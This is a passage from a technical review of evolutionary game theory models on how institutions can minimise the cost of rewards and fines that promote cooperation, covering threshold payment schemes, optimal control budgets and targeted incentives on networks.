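An institution that rewards every cooperator spends the most when nearly everyone already cooperates. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* (Han and Tran-Thanh, 2018) examines whether the institution can stop paying sooner. It pays each cooperator θ when there are at most t cooperators, and nothing when there are more. Han and Tran-Thanh have in mind outside bodies with limited funds, such as an international organisation that supports political parties whose policies it prefers. The always-pay scheme of Duong and Han is the special case t = N − 1, in which cooperators receive θ in every mixed state.

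*Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* gives two reasons for paying cooperators only while their number is below a threshold. Once cooperation is common, it might survive without further payments, and a budget spread over too many people might give each too little to change their behaviour.

### The level of cooperation and the cost

As in the previous section, the long-run level of cooperation depends on the ratio of a lone cooperator's chance of taking over to a lone defector's, which is the product of the odds of gaining a cooperator in each mixed state. If each cooperator receives s₁ when there is one cooperator, s₂ when there are two, and so on, multiplying the odds adds up the payments:

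ratio = e^(β[(N−1)δ + s₁ + s₂ + … + s₍N−1₎]).

Only the sum of the payments matters, so the institution can choose the states in which it pays. Giving 5 to a lone cooperator raises the ratio as much as giving 5 to each of 99 cooperators, which costs 99 times as much per update. Under the threshold scheme the sum is t × θ, and everyone cooperates at least a share ω of the time if

t × θ ≥ ln(ω/(1 − ω))/β − (N − 1)δ.

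Han and Tran-Thanh use the reference case with β = 0.1. Cancelling the defectors' advantage takes 101, and a target of 99% takes another 46, so t × θ must be at least 147. This requires a t of at least 30 with a payment of 5, but only 4 with a payment of 40. A payment of 1 can never produce cooperation half of the time, because t × θ is then at most 99, which is less than 101. Even a target of 40% at that payment requires paying until there are 97 cooperators.

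Two schemes with the same t × θ produce the same ratio, but their costs can differ greatly because they pay different numbers of people and the population spends its time in different states.

### Stopping too early

A large enough payment gives cooperators the advantage below the threshold t, but above it defectors again earn 1.02 more than cooperators. The number of cooperators therefore tends to return to t, and the population reaches full cooperation only by chance.

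Han and Tran-Thanh plot the expected costs on a logarithmic scale. Solving their equations for a payment of 5 gives the following figures, with half of all episodes starting from each uniform state:

| Threshold t | Chance of going from t + 1 cooperators to full cooperation before falling back to t | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.009% | 8,600,000 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 740,000 |
| 91 | 7% | 173,000 |
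| 99 (always pay) | – | 239,000 |

All four schemes meet the 99% target. With t = 30, the institution repeatedly pays about 30 people while it waits for a lucky run with a probability of about 1 in 12,000. Paying 40 to at most four cooperators costs even more, about 380 million per episode. With t = 99, the institution wastes money by paying more than 90 people while the last few defectors change their behaviour. The cheapest threshold for this payment is 91, which costs 28% less than always paying.

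Han and Tran-Thanh also put the turning point at about 90% cooperation. Their explanation that cooperators can then maintain their numbers without help is not quite right, because defectors still earn more. But only a few defectors remain to be converted, and at β = 0.1 their advantage is weak enough for chance to overcome it fairly often.

The most extreme scheme pays a cooperator only when there are no others. According to the 2024 paper on individual rewards, if the payment exceeds the defectors' advantage, the scheme's expected cost grows without limit as selection becomes stronger. Under strong selection, a defector copies the lone cooperator almost every time, but once there are two cooperators the payments stop and one of them switches back, which restarts the payments.

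*Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) also shows that withdrawing an incentive when conditions are good can undermine cooperation. Its model has fines instead of rewards, and a shared resource that recovers when enough people cooperate. If the fines apply only when the resource is scarce, a defector among cooperators with plentiful resources pays no fine and does better than they do, so full cooperation is unstable and the population may cycle. If the fines apply when the resource is abundant and exceed the gain from defecting, a fully cooperative population stays that way. Universal defection is also stable, so these fines can maintain cooperation but may not be able to establish it.

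### How selection intensity changes the best threshold

Han and Tran-Thanh found that, for a given payment, the cheapest threshold usually lay between the extremes when β was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. This threshold was lower for larger payments, and higher when the institution wanted more cooperation. The range of thresholds that cost less than always paying was wider at β = 0.01 than at 0.1. At β = 1, paying in every mixed state was cheapest.

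Strong selection makes it much less likely that the population will reach 100 cooperators without payment. Suppose the institution stops paying at 90 cooperators and there are now 91. The chance of reaching 100 before falling back to 90 is about 10% at β = 0.01 and 6% at β = 0.1, but less than 0.01% at β = 1. With a payment of 5 and β = 1, stopping at 90 costs about 64 million per episode, whereas always paying costs 157,000.

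These comparisons hold the payment fixed, which flatters the threshold scheme. The best threshold for a payment of 5 costs 173,000, but an institution that always pays the minimum of 1.48 spends only 77,000. A fairer test lets both institutions choose their payment. The formulas then give these costs for a 99% target:

| Selection intensity β | Always pay: payment | Always pay: cost | Best threshold t | Payment with threshold | Cost with threshold |
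|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.66 | 295,000 | 77 | 7.28 | 165,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 77,000 | 95 | 1.55 | 64,000 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 55,000 | 99 | 1.07 | 55,000 |

The pattern that Han and Tran-Thanh found still holds. Stopping payments early saves 44% under weak selection, 17% at β = 0.1 and nothing at β = 1. The best schemes raise the payment only modestly and stop fairly late. Making very large payments to a handful of people is not the best scheme at any of these three selection intensities.

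The saving is much larger compared with an institution that keeps rewarding everyone after the last defector has gone. In the previous section, with a random switch every 10,000 updates, such an institution spent about 1.56 million over one wait and one episode at β = 0.1. With t = 95 and a payment of 1.55, the total is about 63,000, because a fully cooperative population receives nothing. Fines would still be cheaper, at about 25,000, and the hybrid scheme would cost 7,900.

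### If the count is wrong or late

The 2024 paper states explicitly that the institution knows how many people cooperate. An institution that always pays only has to recognise each cooperator, but one that stops paying at a threshold also needs to know the total. If it consistently counts too many cooperators, it stops paying too soon, and the damage depends on how few states it pays in.

At β = 0.1, with a threshold of 95 and a payment of 1.55, overcounting cooperators by ten lowers cooperation from 99% to about 95% of the time. With a threshold of 30 and a payment of 5, the same error stops the payments at 20 cooperators and lowers cooperation to 48%. With a threshold of 4 and a payment of 40, overcounting by just two lowers cooperation from more than 99% to 11%.

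The count may also be out of date. In *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025) studied a very large population in which payoffs depend on the past level of cooperation. In one example, cooperating has the higher payoff when few people cooperate, and defecting does when many cooperate. If payoffs respond immediately, the population settles at about 34% cooperators. If the delay exceeds about 4.2 time units, cooperation rises and falls indefinitely, because people keep reacting to incentives that reflect old conditions.

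A threshold reward affects incentives similarly, but it stops abruptly instead of fading. An institution whose data on cooperation arrive late might therefore keep paying too long as cooperation rises and resume too late as it falls. The critical delay of 4.2 is specific to the example and cannot be applied to Han and Tran-Thanh's model.

### If random switches are not rare enough

The 99% target assumes that random switches are so rare that the population spends almost no time in mixed states.

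An early threshold undermines this assumption because it keeps the population mixed. With t = 30 and a payment of 5, the average episode lasts about 126,000 updates in the long run, compared with about 1,000 for t = 95 and a payment of 1.55. If a random switch again ends each uniform period after 10,000 updates on average, the population with t = 30 is mixed more than 90% of the time, and averages about 38 cooperators during that time. Averaged over all states, about 42% of people cooperate, although the formula predicts 99%. With t = 95, the average is about 98%.

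*How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) gives general bounds on how rare mutation must be to guarantee a good approximation. If each behaviour does best when the other is common, the two tend to coexist, and the mutation rate must be below e^(−N)/√N, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 people. In all other games, including those where the institution always pays the same amount, a rate below 1/(N ln N), or about 0.002 for 100 people, is enough. A threshold makes the behaviours tend to coexist, but only weakly when t is close to N, so the first bound is far stricter than the scheme with t = 95 needs.

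An early threshold works worse in larger populations. When two behaviours coexist, the time until one takes over grows exponentially with population size, according to *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*. Under the replicator equation, a threshold scheme never produces full cooperation, and the population settles at the level of cooperation where payments switch on and off.

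More frequent mutation sometimes lowers the cost. In the 2024 paper's simulations of six people, this happened when the institution rewarded only a lone cooperator, probably because random switches in strategy helped the population leave the state in which the institution paid. But the simulations did not count spending when everyone behaved the same way, so they do not give the cost of maintaining cooperation permanently.

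### If large payments to a few have less effect

The formula sets no limit on how far an institution can replace payments in many states with larger payments in a few. At β = 0.1, a payment of 40, forty times the cost of cooperating, leaves a cooperator who compares payoffs with a defector only a 2% chance of switching, and larger payments bring that chance closer to zero. Four states with such payments can then outweigh the 95 in which defectors have the advantage.

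This depends on the Fermi rule's assumption that people almost never copy a neighbour who is much poorer. If people instead copied poorer neighbours at least 10% of the time for reasons unrelated to payoffs, however large the difference, the odds of gaining a cooperator could not exceed 9 to 1 in any state. With a threshold of 4, the population could then cooperate at most 29% of the time, whatever the institution paid. A scheme with a threshold of 95 and a payment of 1.55 would be unaffected, because it raises a cooperator's chance of being copied only slightly above one half.

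With a threshold of t = 4 and a payment of 40, all four cooperators lose their payment when a fifth joins them. Real recipients might therefore discourage others from cooperating to protect their income. Imitation models cannot represent this conflict because their players don't look ahead.

*Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* reports that small payments to many people can reduce cooperation on networks where some people have far more contacts than others. When the threshold is high and payments are too small to deter defection, scattered cooperators survive and defectors exploit them.

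## Budgets that change over time

An institution that can watch cooperation spread does not have to spend at a constant rate. Engineers use optimal control, a branch of mathematics, to work out how to adjust something over time, such as a rocket's thrust, so that it reaches a target at the lowest total cost. Wang and colleagues applied the method to the public goods game in 2019. Each group again gets a pot of nu for either rewards or fines, but the institution can change the budget per head u at any moment. It wants to raise the share of cooperators from x₀ to 1 − δ′, where δ′ is the share of defectors it will tolerate at the end. (The prime distinguishes it from the payoff gap δ.) The institution can take as long as it likes, and it minimises

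total cost = ∫ (nu)²/2 dt.

The cost per unit of time is proportional to the square of the budget, so doubling the budget quadruples the cost. This formula would suit an institution that finds each extra unit of money harder to raise than the last.

### Twice the break-even budget

Let s be the reward or fine per target for each unit of u, which falls from n to 1 for rewards and rises from 1 to n for fines as cooperation spreads. The replicator equation is then

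dx/dt = x(1 − x)(us − k),

where k = (n − r)c/n is the defectors' advantage without incentives. Cooperation spreads only if u is above the break-even budget, k/s.

Wang and colleagues find the best plan with the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a standard tool of optimal control, but there is a shorter route. Since cooperation only has to rise, one can add up the cost over levels of cooperation instead of over time. A small rise dx takes dx/[x(1 − x)(us − k)] units of time, so

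total cost = ∫ n²u² / [2x(1 − x)(us − k)] dx, from x₀ to 1 − δ′.

The budget at one level of cooperation has no effect on the cost at any other level, so the institution can choose the best u for each x separately. Only the factor u²/(us − k) depends on u. Its derivative is zero when 2(us − k) = us, which means us = 2k. The best budget is therefore always exactly twice the break-even budget:

rewards: u = 2kx/(1 − (1 − x)^n)

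fines: u = 2k(1 − x)/(1 − x^n).

A smaller budget spreads cooperation so slowly that the payments last too long, while a larger one raises the squared cost faster than it shortens the payment period.

Moderate errors in the estimate of k increase spending only slightly. By the same formula, an institution that overestimates k by 20% spends 3% more than necessary, and one that underestimates it by 20% spends 7% more. But if the estimate is half the true value or less, cooperation never spreads.

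### Why rewards cost so much more

Under either plan, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = kx(1 − x), so rewards and fines move the population along the same path. The share of cooperators grows exactly as fast as it would have shrunk without incentives. The costs differ because the plans need different budgets along that path.

Wang and colleagues' example has groups of five, r = 3 and c = 1, so k is 0.4. Raising cooperation from 50% to 99% costs 68.57 with rewards and 7.79 with fines. These are totals of squared spending, not amounts of money. The formulas give the following budgets and running totals:

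| Share of cooperators | Budget per head, rewards | Budget per head, fines | Cost so far, rewards | Cost so far, fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.20 | 24 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.16 | 69 | 7.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 114 | 9.7 |

About 65% of the cost of rewards comes from raising cooperation from 90% to 99%, when many cooperators share each pot and the last defectors change slowly. Each further tenfold cut in the number of defectors adds about 46 to the cost of rewards, but less than 2 to the cost of fines.

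The comparison understates the advantage of fines because the objective counts the whole pot for every group, including groups with nobody to punish. At 99% cooperation, only about 5% of groups contain a defector. If the institution kept the unused pots, the cost of fines would fall from 7.79 to about 4.9. The best plan would stay the same, because the share of groups with a defector depends only on x.

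### What squaring the cost does

If the cost is instead proportional to spending, the institution minimises the integral of nu. At each level of cooperation, it therefore minimises u/(us − k), which keeps falling as u rises. Spending faster always lowers the total cost, so there is no best budget unless a cap limits it. In that case, the institution should spend at the cap until it reaches the target.

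The next table compares several plans for the same example under both ways of counting, with every pot counted in full.

| Plan | Rewards, squared cost | Rewards, proportional cost | Fines, squared cost | Fines, proportional cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the break-even budget | 69 | 39 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| Constant budget of 0.5 | 89 | 71 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| Constant budget of 1 | 76 | 30 | 18 | 7.3 |
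| Constant budget of 10 | 508 | 20.3 | 162 | 6.5 |

With proportional costs, spending twice the break-even budget costs twice the theoretical minimum, which is about 19.6 for rewards and 6.4 for fines. For fines, this plan is worse than any of the constant budgets in the table. Fines are still cheaper than rewards, but the minimum for rewards is about three times the minimum for fines, compared with almost nine times with squared costs.

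The advice to spend as fast as possible also depends on the replicator equation, in which a large enough incentive can make behaviour spread at any speed. Under the Fermi rule, a player compares payoffs with another player and copies them with a probability that cannot exceed one. Beyond some point, larger payments therefore increase the total cost without speeding up the change. This is why Duong and Han still find a finite best payment, even though they count costs in proportion to spending.

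In *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, Paarporn, Eksin and colleagues (2018) study an incentive that has a cap but no cost. In their model, cooperators restore a shared resource and defectors deplete it, and the institution can encourage or discourage cooperation up to a fixed limit in either direction. They prove that the best plan always sets the incentive at one of the two limits and switches abruptly between them, which engineers call bang-bang control.

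In one example, the computed plan had the unwelcome side effect of making the resource swing between plenty and scarcity, whereas without any intervention it would have settled at an intermediate level. The institution discouraged cooperation when the resource was near its peak and encouraged it again soon afterwards. The objective was to maximise the total of the squared resource level over time, which probably favoured these swings because squaring gives extra weight to high peaks.

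### After the target

The 2019 objective includes the institution's costs only until the population reaches its target. If the institution then stops paying, the 1% of the population who still defect regain their old advantage. In the example, cooperation takes about 11.5 units of time to rise from 50% to 99%, and it would fall back to 50% along the same path in the same time.

Holding cooperation at 99% requires a break-even budget of 0.396 per head for rewards or 0.082 for fines. In squared terms, this costs 1.96 per unit of time with rewards and 0.083 with fines. Spending on maintenance equals spending on the whole transition after 35 units of time with rewards and about 94 with fines. In practice, an institution that uses fines would need a somewhat larger budget, because fines weaken as defectors become more common, so a small setback at the break-even budget would grow.

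*Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (2026) examines how a government should divide its money between enforcement and education to keep a society compliant at the lowest cost. If education is not effective enough, all the money should go to enforcement. In one example where education is highly effective, an even split needs a budget of 0.045, less than half the 0.099 needed with enforcement alone. An institution that plans only for the transition has no reason to consider such a split, because it ignores how long its effects must last.

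### Fixed payments on networks

In the pot model, the best budget changes with the level of cooperation because the same pot is divided among more or fewer people. This reason does not apply if the institution spends a fixed amount on each target. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the donation game on regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, d. The institution adds an incentive to every interaction, and its cost is again the square of its total spending.

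The smallest incentive that makes cooperation spread depends on how behaviour passes between neighbours. Wang and colleagues derive this minimum for four rules of how behaviour spreads, assuming that payoffs influence the process only weakly. The last two columns show the results of their formulas for b = 2, c = 1 and four neighbours.

| How behaviour spreads | Smallest incentive | Example | Best incentive |
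|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth: a random player dies and the neighbours compete for the place | c − b/d | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Imitation: a random player keeps its behaviour or copies a neighbour, with successful behaviour more likely to win | c − b/(d + 2) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Birth–death: a successful player's offspring replaces a random neighbour | c | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Pairwise comparison: a player compares payoffs with one neighbour | c | 1.00 | 2.00 |

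Under the first two rules, cooperators benefit enough from having other cooperators nearby that the institution can offer a smaller incentive. The best incentive is again twice the minimum under every rule. The number of people to pay changes as cooperation spreads, but at any given level of cooperation it multiplies the cost of every possible payment by the same factor, so it does not affect which payment is best.

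Wang and colleagues point out that because the best incentive is constant, the institution does not have to pay to monitor the overall level of cooperation. It still has to identify whom to reward or fine. In their simulations on random, small-world and scale-free networks, the predicted incentive also had the lowest cost, although it did not produce the fastest change.

In some games, the best incentive changes as cooperation spreads. *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (Aurachman and Punzo, 2026) considers dilemmas in which the defectors' advantage varies with the number of cooperators. In its example for a population where everyone meets everyone, a defector gains 1 against a cooperator and 1.5 against another defector. The best incentive is still twice the current advantage, so it falls from 3 to 2 as cooperation spreads.

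On a regular network, fines cost less than rewards if the initial share of cooperators exceeds δ′, the final share of defectors, and rewards cost less if the initial share is below δ′. Raising cooperation from 1% to 99% costs the same either way, because rewards are expensive near full cooperation, fines are expensive near full defection, and this path comes equally close to both. The same rule holds in the pot model, because swapping cooperators and defectors turns the cost of rewards into the cost of fines.

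### Rewards and fines at the same time

An institution might also use both instruments at once. *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games* (Wang, Cao and Chen, 2023) models an institution that gives each cooperator a reward of pu and each defector a fine of (1 − p)u, where p is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Together, the reward and fine change the payoff gap by u, whatever p is. The best u is 2c for every p, so p affects only the cost.

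The following table uses their cost formulas for a target of 99% and sets the cost of rewards alone at 100 in each row. The last column adds a scheme they do not consider, which switches from rewards to fines at 50% cooperation.

| Initial share of cooperators | Rewards alone | Fines alone | Best fixed mix | Rewards, then fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 64 (p = 0.5) | 11 |
| 10% | 100 | 39 | 37 (p = 0.16) | 11 |
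| 50% | 100 | 5.6 | 5.6 (p = 0) | 5.6 |

When cooperation starts at 1%, an even mix of rewards and fines costs 36% less than either alone. Under the mix, everyone receives a reward or a fine of half the size, so spending stays level. Rewards or fines alone make spending peak, which is expensive because cost rises with the square of spending. If cost were proportional to spending, a fixed mix would cost a weighted average of rewards alone and fines alone, and mixing would save nothing.

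When cooperators start at 1% of the population, a policy that switches between rewards and punishments costs about a sixth as much as the best fixed mix of the two. A fixed mix therefore makes sense mainly for an institution that cannot tell when cooperators become the majority, or cannot change its rules once it has announced them.

### When people misjudge each other's payoffs

In all these models, people who consider copying someone see that person's payoff correctly. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* and find that errors can make cooperation cheaper to establish. In their donation game, a cooperator sees a defector's payoff multiplied by 1 − e₁, and a defector sees a cooperator's payoff multiplied by 1 − e₂. People therefore underestimate the other's payoff when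 the error is positive and overestimate it when the error is negative. Everyone knows their own payoff. The institution uses the same combination of rewards and fines as before.

If payoffs have only a weak influence on copying, the spread of cooperation depends on

(2 − e₂) × (cooperator's payoff) − (2 − e₁) × (defector's payoff).

When both errors equal e, this is just the true payoff gap multiplied by 2 − e. The best incentive is still 2c, but the speed of change is different. The cost relative to a population without errors is

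2/(2 − e).

Errors of this kind therefore lower the cost only if e is negative, meaning that people overestimate each other's payoffs. If they overestimate by half, payoff differences look larger, so behaviour changes faster and the cost falls by 20%, whereas underestimating by half raises the cost by a third.

When the two errors differ, Wang and colleagues show that they lower the cost if

2(2 − e₂) − [2 − e₁ + (e₁ − e₂)p]² < 2(e₁ − e₂)bB/(cA).

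The numbers A and B depend on the starting point, the target and the mix of incentives:

A = ∫ w²/[x(1 − x)] dx

B = ∫ w²/(1 − x) dx,

both from x₀ to 1 − δ′, where w = px + (1 − p)(1 − x). A measures the cost of the transition without errors. The term with B captures the help that cooperation gets when cooperators underestimate defectors' payoffs and defectors overestimate those of cooperators. This help grows with x, since both behaviours earn more when there are more cooperators to benefit from.

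The squared term on the left of the condition measures how strongly people perceive the incentive. Because of this term, the same errors in perceiving payoffs can lower the cost of one instrument and raise the cost of the other. Suppose cooperators underestimate defectors' payoffs by 20% and defectors overestimate cooperators' payoffs by 20%, with b = 2 and c = 1. According to the formulas, raising cooperation from 50% to 99% then costs 39% less with rewards than it would without errors, but about 4% more with fines. Rewards cost less because defectors overestimate the reward along with the rest of a cooperator's payoff. Fines cost more because cooperators perceive only 80% of the fine.

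Wang and colleagues also searched for the errors that save the most and arrived at an extreme case, in which cooperators think defectors earn nothing and defectors think cooperators earn twice what they actually earn. The direction of these errors makes sense, because they leave cooperators with little reason to switch and give defectors a strong one. But the cost formula does not apply to this case when b = 2 and c = 1, the values in the paper's other examples, because cooperation would spread without any incentive once it passed 75%, and the formula would give a negative payment above that level.

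The errors in this model are constant biases that everyone with the same behaviour shares. The result does not cover random mistakes that cancel out on average, or people who deliberately misreport what they earn, which Wang and colleagues expect would change the best scheme and its cost.

### When the institution does not know the payoffs

Spending twice the break-even budget requires an estimate of the defectors' advantage, which the institution may not have. *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control* (2024) describes a method that adjusts the strength of the intervention as the population evolves, so the institution needs only limited information about payoffs. The method does not minimise spending, but it can move a population from one stable state to another, stabilise a state that would otherwise be unstable, or hold the population at a point where it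 would never settle by itself.

Other research examines how much money an outside mediator needs to influence players who learn from experience instead of copying one another. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) assumes that, over a long game, each player comes to earn at least as much on average as they would have by always playing the best single action. The mediator can add payments but not impose fines. A total budget that stays fixed however long the game lasts is not enough, because the total payoff these players lose through mistakes can keep growing. But the budget can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

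*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) extends this to a mediator who has to learn the players' preferences while steering them. The average payment again shrinks to zero while the total may keep growing.

In both papers, the mediator steers players towards an equilibrium of the original game, where nobody gains by deviating even without payments. The mediator therefore has to pay only while players are learning to play it. Cooperation in the donation game is not such an equilibrium, because defecting always earns c more, so a mediator limited to rewards must keep paying each cooperator at least c in every round. A reliable threat of fines would avoid this ongoing cost.

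*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) allows for outcomes that need permanent payments. The principal, who makes the payments, also starts without knowing the players' preferences, but maximises its own average reward minus what it pays. In the donation game, such a principal would pay for lasting cooperation only if each act of cooperation were worth more to it than c.

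## Choosing whom to pay on a network

In most of the models so far, everyone meets everyone, so no cooperator is safer than another. When people deal only with their neighbours, cooperators can survive in clusters, where they mostly benefit one another. Paying a cooperator deep inside a cluster is a waste, because that person has no defecting neighbour to copy or win over. At the edge, the same payment may keep a cooperator from defecting or lead a neighbouring defector to cooperate.

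### Paying at the edge of a cluster

*Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this distinction can save. Its model places 10,000 players on a square grid whose edges wrap around, and about half of them cooperate at the start. In each generation, every player plays with four neighbours, then copies the highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than the player did. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.8 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours therefore earns 4, while a defector surrounded by cooperators earns 7.2.

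Under the population rule, the institution pays every cooperator θ until the total number of cooperators passes a threshold, as in the scheme of Han and Tran-Thanh. Under the neighbourhood rule, it pays a cooperator only if the number of cooperators among their four neighbours is within a set limit. With a limit of three, the institution pays every cooperator who has at least one defecting neighbour, and with a limit of four, it pays all cooperators.

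The population rule produced high cooperation only with a threshold above about 85% of the population. With lower thresholds, payments stopped too early, cooperation fell and payments started again. The neighbourhood rule with a limit of two or less led to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors that the institution had to support in every generation. Limits of three and four both led quickly to full cooperation, but at very different costs, because spending rose as cooperators multiplied under a limit of four and fell as clusters merged and their edges disappeared under a limit of three.

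The limit of three requires a larger payment. A lone defector earns 7.2, and each of its cooperating neighbours earns 3 plus any payment, so the defector switches once the payment exceeds 4.2. A payment above 4.2 is enough if the institution pays everyone. If it pays slightly less, lone defectors survive indefinitely. The cooperators next to them also survive, because they can see that the cooperators behind them earn 4 plus the payment.

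Under the limit of three, cooperators behind the edge receive no payment and earn only 4, so cooperators at the edge have no better-paid cooperator to copy. A cooperator with two defecting neighbours earns 2 plus the payment, so the payment must be at least 5.2 to match the defector's 7.2. With payments between 4.2 and 5.2, the limit of three produces endless cycles, and paying everyone is cheaper.

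Han and colleagues also tried the Fermi rule, under which players occasionally copy poorer neighbours. This copying breaks up the patterns in which defectors survive, so a payment of 3 was enough to reach full cooperation under both limits. Paying all cooperators cost 2.1 million in total, or about 70 payments per player. Paying only those with a defecting neighbour cost 220,000, or about 7 payments per player.

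The difference would grow over time. Payments under the neighbourhood rule stop when no defectors remain, whereas an institution that kept rewarding all 10,000 cooperators would spend another 30,000 every generation. Like fines, rewards under this rule therefore cost little when almost everyone cooperates.

An institution that can also see what people earn could pay each threatened cooperator just enough to earn more than the highest-earning defector nearby. Han and colleagues found that this costs only slightly less than the limit of three.

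The neighbourhood rule can cost more than the best population rule. *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?* (2021) found this in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. One possible reason is that the simulations included random switches, which keep creating new edges. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) examines whether local rules are also better for total welfare.

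### Networks with hubs

On a grid everyone has four neighbours, but many real networks are scale-free, meaning that a few hubs have very many contacts and most people have few. *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019) studies the same game with 5,000 players on two kinds of scale-free network, both with an average of about four contacts per player. Two contacts of the same player are rarely connected to each other in the first kind but often are in the second, a property called high clustering.

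In the network with low clustering, most players cooperated even without payments, and moderate payments to many cooperators made things worse. In one example, the institution paid 5 to every cooperator whenever at most 80% of players cooperated. The payoffs suggest that this can backfire because new cooperators also enrich well-connected defectors. A paid cooperator with no cooperating neighbours earns 5, while a defector who exploits one or two people earns at most 3.6 and so switches to cooperating. But a well-connected defector gains 1.8 for each contact who starts to cooperate. With three such contacts, the defector earns 5.4, and the contacts start to defect again.

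Without payments, the defectors in such a neighbourhood would run out of people to exploit, earn nothing and pose little threat to cooperators nearby. The payments keep supplying them with cooperators to exploit, which raises their earnings and helps them invade other clusters. Cooperation then rises and falls in cycles. Many of these cycles would end in full cooperation after about 250 generations, but by then the institution would have spent a prohibitive amount.

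The network with high clustering responded much better. Without payments, the outcome depended largely on whether the hubs started as cooperators or defectors. If cooperation began to collapse, even very small payments to the remaining cooperators restored it completely. Continuing to pay once more than half the population cooperated raised the cost and achieved almost nothing.

Paying only hubs had little effect in the network with low clustering, because cooperators already occupied the hubs and the remaining defectors were poorly connected players whom the payments did not reach. Defecting hubs are also expensive to convert. A hub with 100 cooperating contacts earns 180 by defecting and 100 by cooperating, so a payment of 5 covers little of the difference.

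The neighbourhood rule lowered cooperation under a wider range of settings than any other rule in this network. It could achieve full cooperation only if the institution paid nearly every cooperator with a defecting neighbour, and paid enough to convert the defectors. Cimpeanu and colleagues added a second condition that excluded players with less than 5% as many contacts as the largest hub. This almost eliminated the risk of lowering cooperation, but it also reduced the gains from very large payments, because defectors could survive among the excluded players.

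The same three researchers found in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* that under the Fermi rule, payments could reduce cooperation in highly clustered networks too. The cheapest effective schemes still cost at most a tenth as much in these networks as in networks with low clustering. In both kinds of network, the neighbourhood rule was the cheapest way to reach the highest levels of cooperation, but it was also the most likely to do damage if the institution chose the wrong payment or threshold. An institution that knows little about the network and can afford only moderate payments may therefore do better to pay nobody.

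### Dividing a group's budget unevenly

An institution may instead give each group a fixed pot and decide how the members share it. Chen and Perc (2014), in *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments*, studied this in a public goods game on a scale-free network. Each player belongs to one group centred on themselves and one centred on each neighbour. A group's pot is u times its number of members, and each recipient's share is proportional to

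(number of contacts)^α.

If α is 0, everyone who qualifies gets the same share. If α is 1, a cooperator with 20 contacts gets five times as much from a pot as one with four. Hubs collect more in total even when shares are equal, because they belong to more groups. If everyone cooperates, a player with 20 contacts then collects 21u and one with four collects 5u.

Equal shares worked best when contributions did not grow (r = 1) and the budget was moderate, for example 0.5 per member. Giving more to hubs kept them cooperating, but poorly connected cooperators then earned less than the defectors around them. Defectors took over the hubs when poorly connected players received more. When contributions doubled (r = 2), favouring hubs worked better, and a budget of 0.3 could then produce full cooperation. Cooperation could spread outwards from the hubs because the public good itself now helped cooperators.

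Fines followed the same pattern when players compared total earnings. When they compared average earnings per game and r was 3, fining hubs less than other defectors was better at some budgets. There are few hubs, so concentrating fines on them leaves most defectors unpunished.

### When people want to match their neighbours

In some games, rewards cannot backfire. *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* (Riehl, Ramazi and Cao, 2017) considers players who copy their highest-earning neighbour and earn most when their neighbours behave as they do. It proves that once such a network has settled down, rewarding one behaviour never causes anyone to abandon it. The proof does not cover social dilemmas, because defectors earn most when their neighbours cooperate.

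For games that meet the condition, Riehl and colleagues propose choosing whom to reward one person at a time, based on how many people would change their behaviour per unit of reward. In simulations, this method came close to the lowest possible cost.

In *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations*, Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues (2025) studied whom an institution should pay to get 90% of 1,000 people to adopt a new technology at the lowest cost, when the technology spreads partly through conformity. In many cases, it was cheapest to pay people who already liked the technology. If the institution knew only the network, it did best to pay well-connected people when most people resisted the change, and poorly connected people when most were in favour.

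Hubs can influence many people, but they often went back to their old behaviour under pressure from the many contacts who had not changed. When Mittal and colleagues made adoption irreversible, hubs became the cheapest targets in more cases. These results apply to behaviour that people prefer once it is common, unlike cooperation in the donation game.

### Fixed agents instead of payments

An institution could also place computer-controlled players, or bots, in the network. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) replaced a random fraction p of the players with bots that follow fixed rules. The remaining players copy one another but not the bots, and payoffs only weakly influence copying. Neutral bots neither help nor harm their neighbours. Reciprocating bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

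Without bots, cooperation has the advantage in this model if b/c, the benefit of cooperating divided by its cost, exceeds the number of neighbours k. If b/c is smaller, the minimum share of bots that gives cooperation the advantage is

neutral bots: p = (k − b/c)/(k − 1)

reciprocating bots: p = (k − b/c)/((k − 1)b/c).

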